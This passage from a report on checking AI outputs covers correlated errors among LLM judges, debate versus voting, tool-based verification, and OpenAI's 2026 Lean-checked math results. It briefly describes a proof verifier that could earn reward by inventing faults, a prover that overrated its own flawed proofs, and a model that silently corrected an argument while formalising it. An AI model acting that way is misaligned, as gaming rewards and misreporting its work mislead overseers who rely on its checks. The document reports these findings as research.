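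The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula that reduced Xin's eight verdicts to about 1.7 independent ones, $k$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ are worth this many independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

Five judges with this correlation would be equivalent to almost 2.0 independent votes, and adding more judges could not raise that number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The table gives Kohli's results on 1,000 items per task. The independent prediction is the accuracy a majority vote would have if the judges kept their individual error rates but made independent errors.

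| Task | Vote of nine | Best single judge | Independent prediction | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| The same task, other sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| Better of two responses (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every task, but a developer needs labelled examples to identify it. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the pattern of agreement, closed at most 11% of the gap to the prediction for independent judges. Having the judges reason before they voted raised the correlation to 0.456.

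Unanimous agreement was also weak evidence of correctness. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1% of these verdicts were wrong. A system that treats such agreement as near certainty would therefore let through many more errors than its developer expects.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 within the same company and 0.39 across companies. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. This qualifies the advice to choose a verifier from another family. Lu and colleagues studied older and mostly smaller models, and measured how well a verifier checks a solver, while Kohli measured how similarly judges err. Both results suggest measuring the overlap in errors directly, because models from different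 companies can still make the same mistakes.

Ambiguous labels may explain some of the correlation, but they don't seem to be the main cause. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and models may share an interpretation of "contradiction" that differs from that of most annotators. But even on MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes, and the result was 2.0 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. In all four tasks, judges choose among two or three labels, so the numbers may differ for judges of long answers or programs.

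### Debate compared with voting

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model, or several different models, answer the same question independently. Unlike judges in a panel, which never see each other's verdicts, each model then reads the others' answers and reasoning and may revise its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the system usually takes a majority vote. Researchers hope that a model will recognise a better argument when it reads one.

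Debate often gives more accurate answers than a single attempt, but it uses several times as much computation. A fair test therefore compares it with a vote over enough sampled answers to use a similar amount of computation. In the 2023 test by Huang and colleagues, voting was more accurate than debate.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a small model debate and compared the result with a vote on their first answers, which used less computation because it required no debate. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% over seven benchmarks with a single answer, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with the vote. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

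On Qwen, the vote's lead came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. The debate's arithmetic score was lower than that of a single answer. On the other six benchmarks, the debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. On Llama, the vote stayed about two points ahead even without arithmetic.

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each debater holds a weight for every possible answer and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. It then adds one to an answer's weight for each debater that gave it. Suppose every debater starts with a weight of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, which gives it a 60% chance of being right. On average, five answers will include three right and two wrong, so the new weights will average 9 and 6, which is still 60%. A debater's accuracy may rise or fall in a particular debate, but its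 expected value never changes. Such a quantity is called a martingale.

By contrast, a majority vote on the debaters' first answers raises accuracy immediately. If five debaters answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time.

The explanation assumes that a wrong answer persuades as well as a right one, which supporters of debate would dispute. In Choi's experiments, the debaters' average accuracy did stay nearly flat from round to round. But Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* that debaters corrected more answers than they spoiled. In a test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before the first exchange to 87.2% after it, then stayed there through further rounds. Reading other answers can therefore help, but it might help less than drawing more samples.

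Ferreira and colleagues tested this with 23 open models of up to 109 billion parameters. They compared a three-round debate among three copies of each model, which produced nine responses, with a vote over nine independent answers. The table gives average accuracy on 100 questions per task.

| Task | Single answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
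| School word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Only the difference on common sense is statistically significant. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debaters also read each other's responses, so debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Debate also hardly improved factual writing. In biographies of computer scientists, the reference article supported 54.6% of checkable claims with a single model and 55.6% with a debate.

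A software fault at first made debate look worse than voting. When transcripts exceeded the amount of text that a model could process at once, the software cut them without warning. Fixing this reduced debate's average deficit from 1.8 points to roughly zero. Other studies that found debate inferior may have had the same problem.

Ferreira and colleagues found that debate became less accurate when they gave copies of a model different characters, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. Three almost identical characters did the most harm, so the loss came from role-playing itself and not from the differences between the roles. Teams of different models corrected each other more often than teams of identical models, overturning 64% of wrong first-round majorities compared with 43%. But a vote over independent answers from the same mixed teams was still more accurate on average than their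 debates, at 89.4% compared with 88.4%.

Other recent comparisons mostly agree. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (May 2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), three models improved at least as much on hard knowledge questions by revising their answers on their own as by debating. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that extra rounds of discussion before the vote lowered accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions.

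In at least one exception, debate beat a majority vote that used the same number of calls. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to infer unstated attributes of products. Two debaters over five rounds reached 87.9%, compared with 86.7% for a majority vote, and each method used ten calls in total. Five debaters over two rounds also used ten calls but scored only 86.2%, so the advantage depended on how the calls were split between debaters and rounds.

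Most of these tests used small or older models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small ones because the strongest models already answer nearly all such benchmark questions correctly, which leaves little for debate to improve. They also cite research on supervising AI systems, in which debate has been most useful when the debaters have information that the judge lacks.

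## Checks by running code, solving constraints and proving theorems

Language models from different companies can all accept the same mistake when they judge an answer, partly because they learned from similar text. A calculator or a code interpreter applies fixed rules, so its result doesn't depend on how convincing the answer sounds. But these tools can check only what has been translated into a form they can process, and in many systems a language model does the translation.

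| Program | What it receives | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | A sum such as 17 × 24 = 408 | The multiplication is right | The problem may have called for a division |
| Unit test | An input and the expected output | The code gives that output for that input | Other inputs, or the expected output itself |
| Constraint solver | Conditions written as formulas | Some solution meets all of them, or none does | The formulas may misstate the problem |
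| Proof assistant | A theorem and its proof in a formal language | The theorem follows from its assumptions | The theorem may not be the intended one |

### Revising with an interpreter

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, built an early loop around such tools:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. The model calls a tool and receives the result.
3. The model writes a critique in response to the prompt "What's the problem with the above answer?"
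4. If the critique finds the answer correct, the loop ends. Otherwise, the model revises the answer and returns to step 2.

For mathematical word problems, the model first answered with a Python program. The interpreter returned an error message or the computed value. The model could revise up to four times, stopping early if the result stayed the same for two revisions in a row.

The researchers repeated the test without the interpreter's output to measure how much the tool contributed. The table gives accuracy in percent for two older OpenAI models. SVAMP contains simple word problems, and the TabMWP problems refer to tables.

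| Model and test | First program | Revised with the interpreter | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 70.1 | 72.2 | 68.3 |
| Text-davinci-003, SVAMP | 84.0 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Text-davinci-003, TabMWP | 64.6 | 87.6 | 84.9 |
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 72.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| ChatGPT, SVAMP | 82.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| ChatGPT, TabMWP | 75.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 |

Gou and colleagues conclude that outside feedback is crucial, but these figures only partly support this. Without the interpreter, text-davinci-003 fell below its first score on GSM8K. However, ChatGPT kept 4.5 points of its 5.7-point gain on GSM8K, and both models kept most of their large gains on TabMWP. The interpreter never added more than 3.9 points. It can show that a program crashed or returned 12, but not that 12 is the wrong answer. A program that adds two numbers when it should subtract them runs without an error,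 so the model still has to detect the mistake.

Search results made more difference. On three sets of factual questions, revision with Google raised ChatGPT's average F1 score by 7.7 points, compared with 2.3 points without it. For text-davinci-003, the gain was 5.6 points with Google and zero without it.

The third task was to make text less offensive, using feedback from Perspective, a program that scores toxicity. With these scores, the share of prompts for which ChatGPT produced at least one toxic text in 25 tries fell from 19% to 4%. Without the scores, it rose to 22%. But Perspective also graded the final texts, so the result shows that its feedback helped ChatGPT produce texts that Perspective scored as less toxic. Human readers might have judged the texts differently.

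### When the tests are wrong

Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the largest number in a list. The model writes one that starts with zero and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. The function passes a test with 3, 9 and 4 and another with 1 and 2. But given −5 and −2, it returns zero, which isn't in the list. To catch this error, whoever writes the tests has to think of including a list with only negative numbers.

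Often nobody supplies tests, so the model writes its own. If it misreads "within ten business days" as ten calendar days, it will probably make the same mistake in both the program and the tests. The interpreter then runs both correctly, and the incorrect program passes.

Tests can also reject correct programs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that uses unit tests to grade each solution. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The auditors chose problems that were likely to have faulty tests, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but these 82 problems alone make up about 16% of it.

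A test that wrongly fails a correct program does more harm in a revision loop than in a benchmark. The benchmark only records a false failure, but a model in a revision loop may keep changing the program until it passes the flawed test, making it worse for the user with each round.

### Translating a policy into logic

A constraint solver can check an answer written in ordinary language if the answer is first translated into formulas. Several products do this for company policies. A language model writes the rules in a policy document as logical formulas, which a person can review. Each time a chatbot answers a question, a model translates the question and the answer into the same notation, and the solver tests whether the answer follows from the rules.

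Let $R$ stand for the rules, $A$ for the facts that the user has given and $C$ for the chatbot's claim. The claim follows if no possible situation satisfies

$$R \land A \land \lnot C$$

that is, if the rules and the facts can't hold while the claim is false. The claim contradicts the policy if $R \land A \land C$ is impossible. If both formulas have solutions, the answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned.

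A company's policy might grant parental leave only to employees who have worked full time for at least 12 months. An employee writes that she joined 14 months ago, and the chatbot replies that she can take leave. The solver searches for a case that fits the policy and her message but in which she can't take leave, and it finds one where she works part time. The system can then have the chatbot ask about her hours. If she had already said that she works part time, the solver would have found that the reply contradicts the policy.

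The solver is reliable, but either translation can be wrong. If the model translates "at least 12 months" as "more than 12 months", the solver will reject every correct answer about an employee with exactly 12 months of service. A reviewer can correct this mistake in the rules once, but normally nobody reviews the translation of each answer, because it happens while the user is waiting. A system can translate the answer several times and use the solver to test whether the versions are equivalent, though they may all contain the same error.

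Amazon Web Services sells a check of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, and advertises a verification accuracy of up to 99%. Independent tests of this figure are hard to find. The figure is a maximum, and it gives neither the average accuracy nor the false-accept rate.

### A pipeline for written proofs

Many problems in advanced mathematics require a proof, and a proof written in ordinary language has no final number to compare with an answer key. Most pipelines therefore still use a model to judge these proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both write and check proofs.

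They trained the verifier first. Mathematicians graded model-written proofs as complete and rigorous (1), sound apart from small errors or omissions (0.5), or fatally flawed (0). The verifier learned to list the faults in a proof and grade it, and it received a higher reward the closer its grade was to the mathematicians'. But it could still earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right low grade and justifying it with faults that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained another model to judge whether the reported faults were real, and included its judgment in the reward. The average quality of the fault reports, as scored by that same model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before.

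The model that wrote the proofs had a different weakness. When it had to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. Its training therefore rewarded both parts:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

A sound proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. A fatally flawed proof scores 0 if the model claims it is perfect, but 0.24 if the model grades it correctly and describes its real faults, so the model scores higher by admitting an error than by hiding it.

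For the hardest problems, the finished model works through a long search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs.
2. It checks each proof 64 times, in separate runs.
3. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average grades and pairs each with eight of its fault reports, preferring reports that found something.
4. The model writes a revised proof for each pair, which adds 512 proofs to the pool.
5. The system repeats the selection and revision until a proof passes all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds.

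If every revised proof also gets 64 checks, a single round takes almost 33,000 checks. Repeating the checks helps catch flaws that are hard to spot. If each check has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw, 64 independent checks all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But a flaw that the model can never detect passes all 64. Requiring a proof to pass every check can also reject sound proofs. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a sound proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time.

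Human experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem in three competitions.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, and part of a fifth | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the last | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks and that the model usually identified the real faults in the others. The results don't include a count of wrong proofs that passed, which is what someone with an unsolved problem would most want to know. Only four of the 24 graded proofs fell short of full marks, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Even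 if the internal check had rejected all four, its false-accept rate could still be as high as about 50%.

In a separate test on 31 problems from the olympiad's 2024 shortlist, proofs scored higher as the model revised them, up to seven times. The project's own verifier graded the proofs, so some of the improvement may come from proofs that suit the verifier better without being sounder.

### What a proof assistant certifies

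A proof assistant checks a proof without relying on the model's judgement. In Lean, the one that most AI companies use, the user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program then accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and from definitions and theorems that Lean has already accepted. The word "sorry" marks a step that the user has left unproven. When OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, the Lean files contained no "sorry", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). A model generated the arguments, but OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that staff helped to formalise them and that OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness.

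Lean checks the formal theorem exactly as the user wrote it. Suppose someone wants to prove a statement about all numbers above 5 but accidentally also requires the number to be below 3. No such number exists, so the theorem is true whatever it concludes, and Lean will accept a proof of it. So someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the formal statement and confirm that it means what it should. This is usually much less work than reading the proof.

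Even a correct formal theorem doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The polynomial

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$$

is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorises it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. This can't be right, since it gives −1 at $x=0$, where the polynomial is 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to turn their argument into Lean. The model silently used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only that Lean had approved the proof would wrongly conclude that the written version was sound.

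The same thing can happen with research papers. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Bastounis and colleagues found differences between the paper and the Lean code. To bound a certain function's derivatives up to order $m$, the paper uses derivatives of another function up to order $m+4$, while the Lean code requires them up to $m+5$. The Lean result is therefore weaker and doesn't confirm the paper's bound. Another estimate is stated and proved differently in the code.

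They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore seems to have been proved, but mathematicians who want to reuse an intermediate result from the paper can't rely on the Lean check to show that it is correct.

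Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve for every program. Their argument likewise concerns all possible mathematical texts, so it rules out a perfect automatic translator, but someone can still compare one particular paper with its code. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about that passage, it pointed out the mismatch in derivatives in under four minutes.

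A more practical obstacle is the amount of work it takes to formalise a proof. Epoch AI describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean. The paper could cite a deep theorem, but Lean's library didn't contain it, so the formal version had to prove it from scratch. Combinatorics problems with short, self-contained proofs therefore take far less work to certify than results that build on decades of specialised research.

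### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI tested these methods on a much larger scale on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of those without one might contain errors.

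This warning matters because the starting set is large. Suppose the model found sound proofs for 350 of the 4,000 problems and wrong ones for the other 3,650. A check that accepts only 1% of wrong proofs would still accept about 37 of them, roughly one for every ten sound proofs. OpenAI hasn't published this error rate for its internal checks, so outsiders can't calculate the actual figure.

The first errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes. These 17 papers make up 2.4% of the collection, a lower limit on the share with problems. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722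 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI. If an internal audit did find it, that would suggest the company's own checks can still find errors that they missed before publication.

Outside review has been slow. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, in the part that Lean hasn't checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted hasn't endorsed the findings.

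Poor writing makes the review harder. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown away the paper on one of his favourite problems because he couldn't follow it. Experts can't easily find errors in an argument they can't follow, so a lack of reported errors is weak evidence that such a paper is correct. By late November 2026, reviewers had given opinions on individual manuscripts, but a systematic count of how many were correct was still hard to find.

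OpenAI's largest claim since then came on 26 October, when it announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Outsiders cannot check the 1,147-page proof because the company has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.
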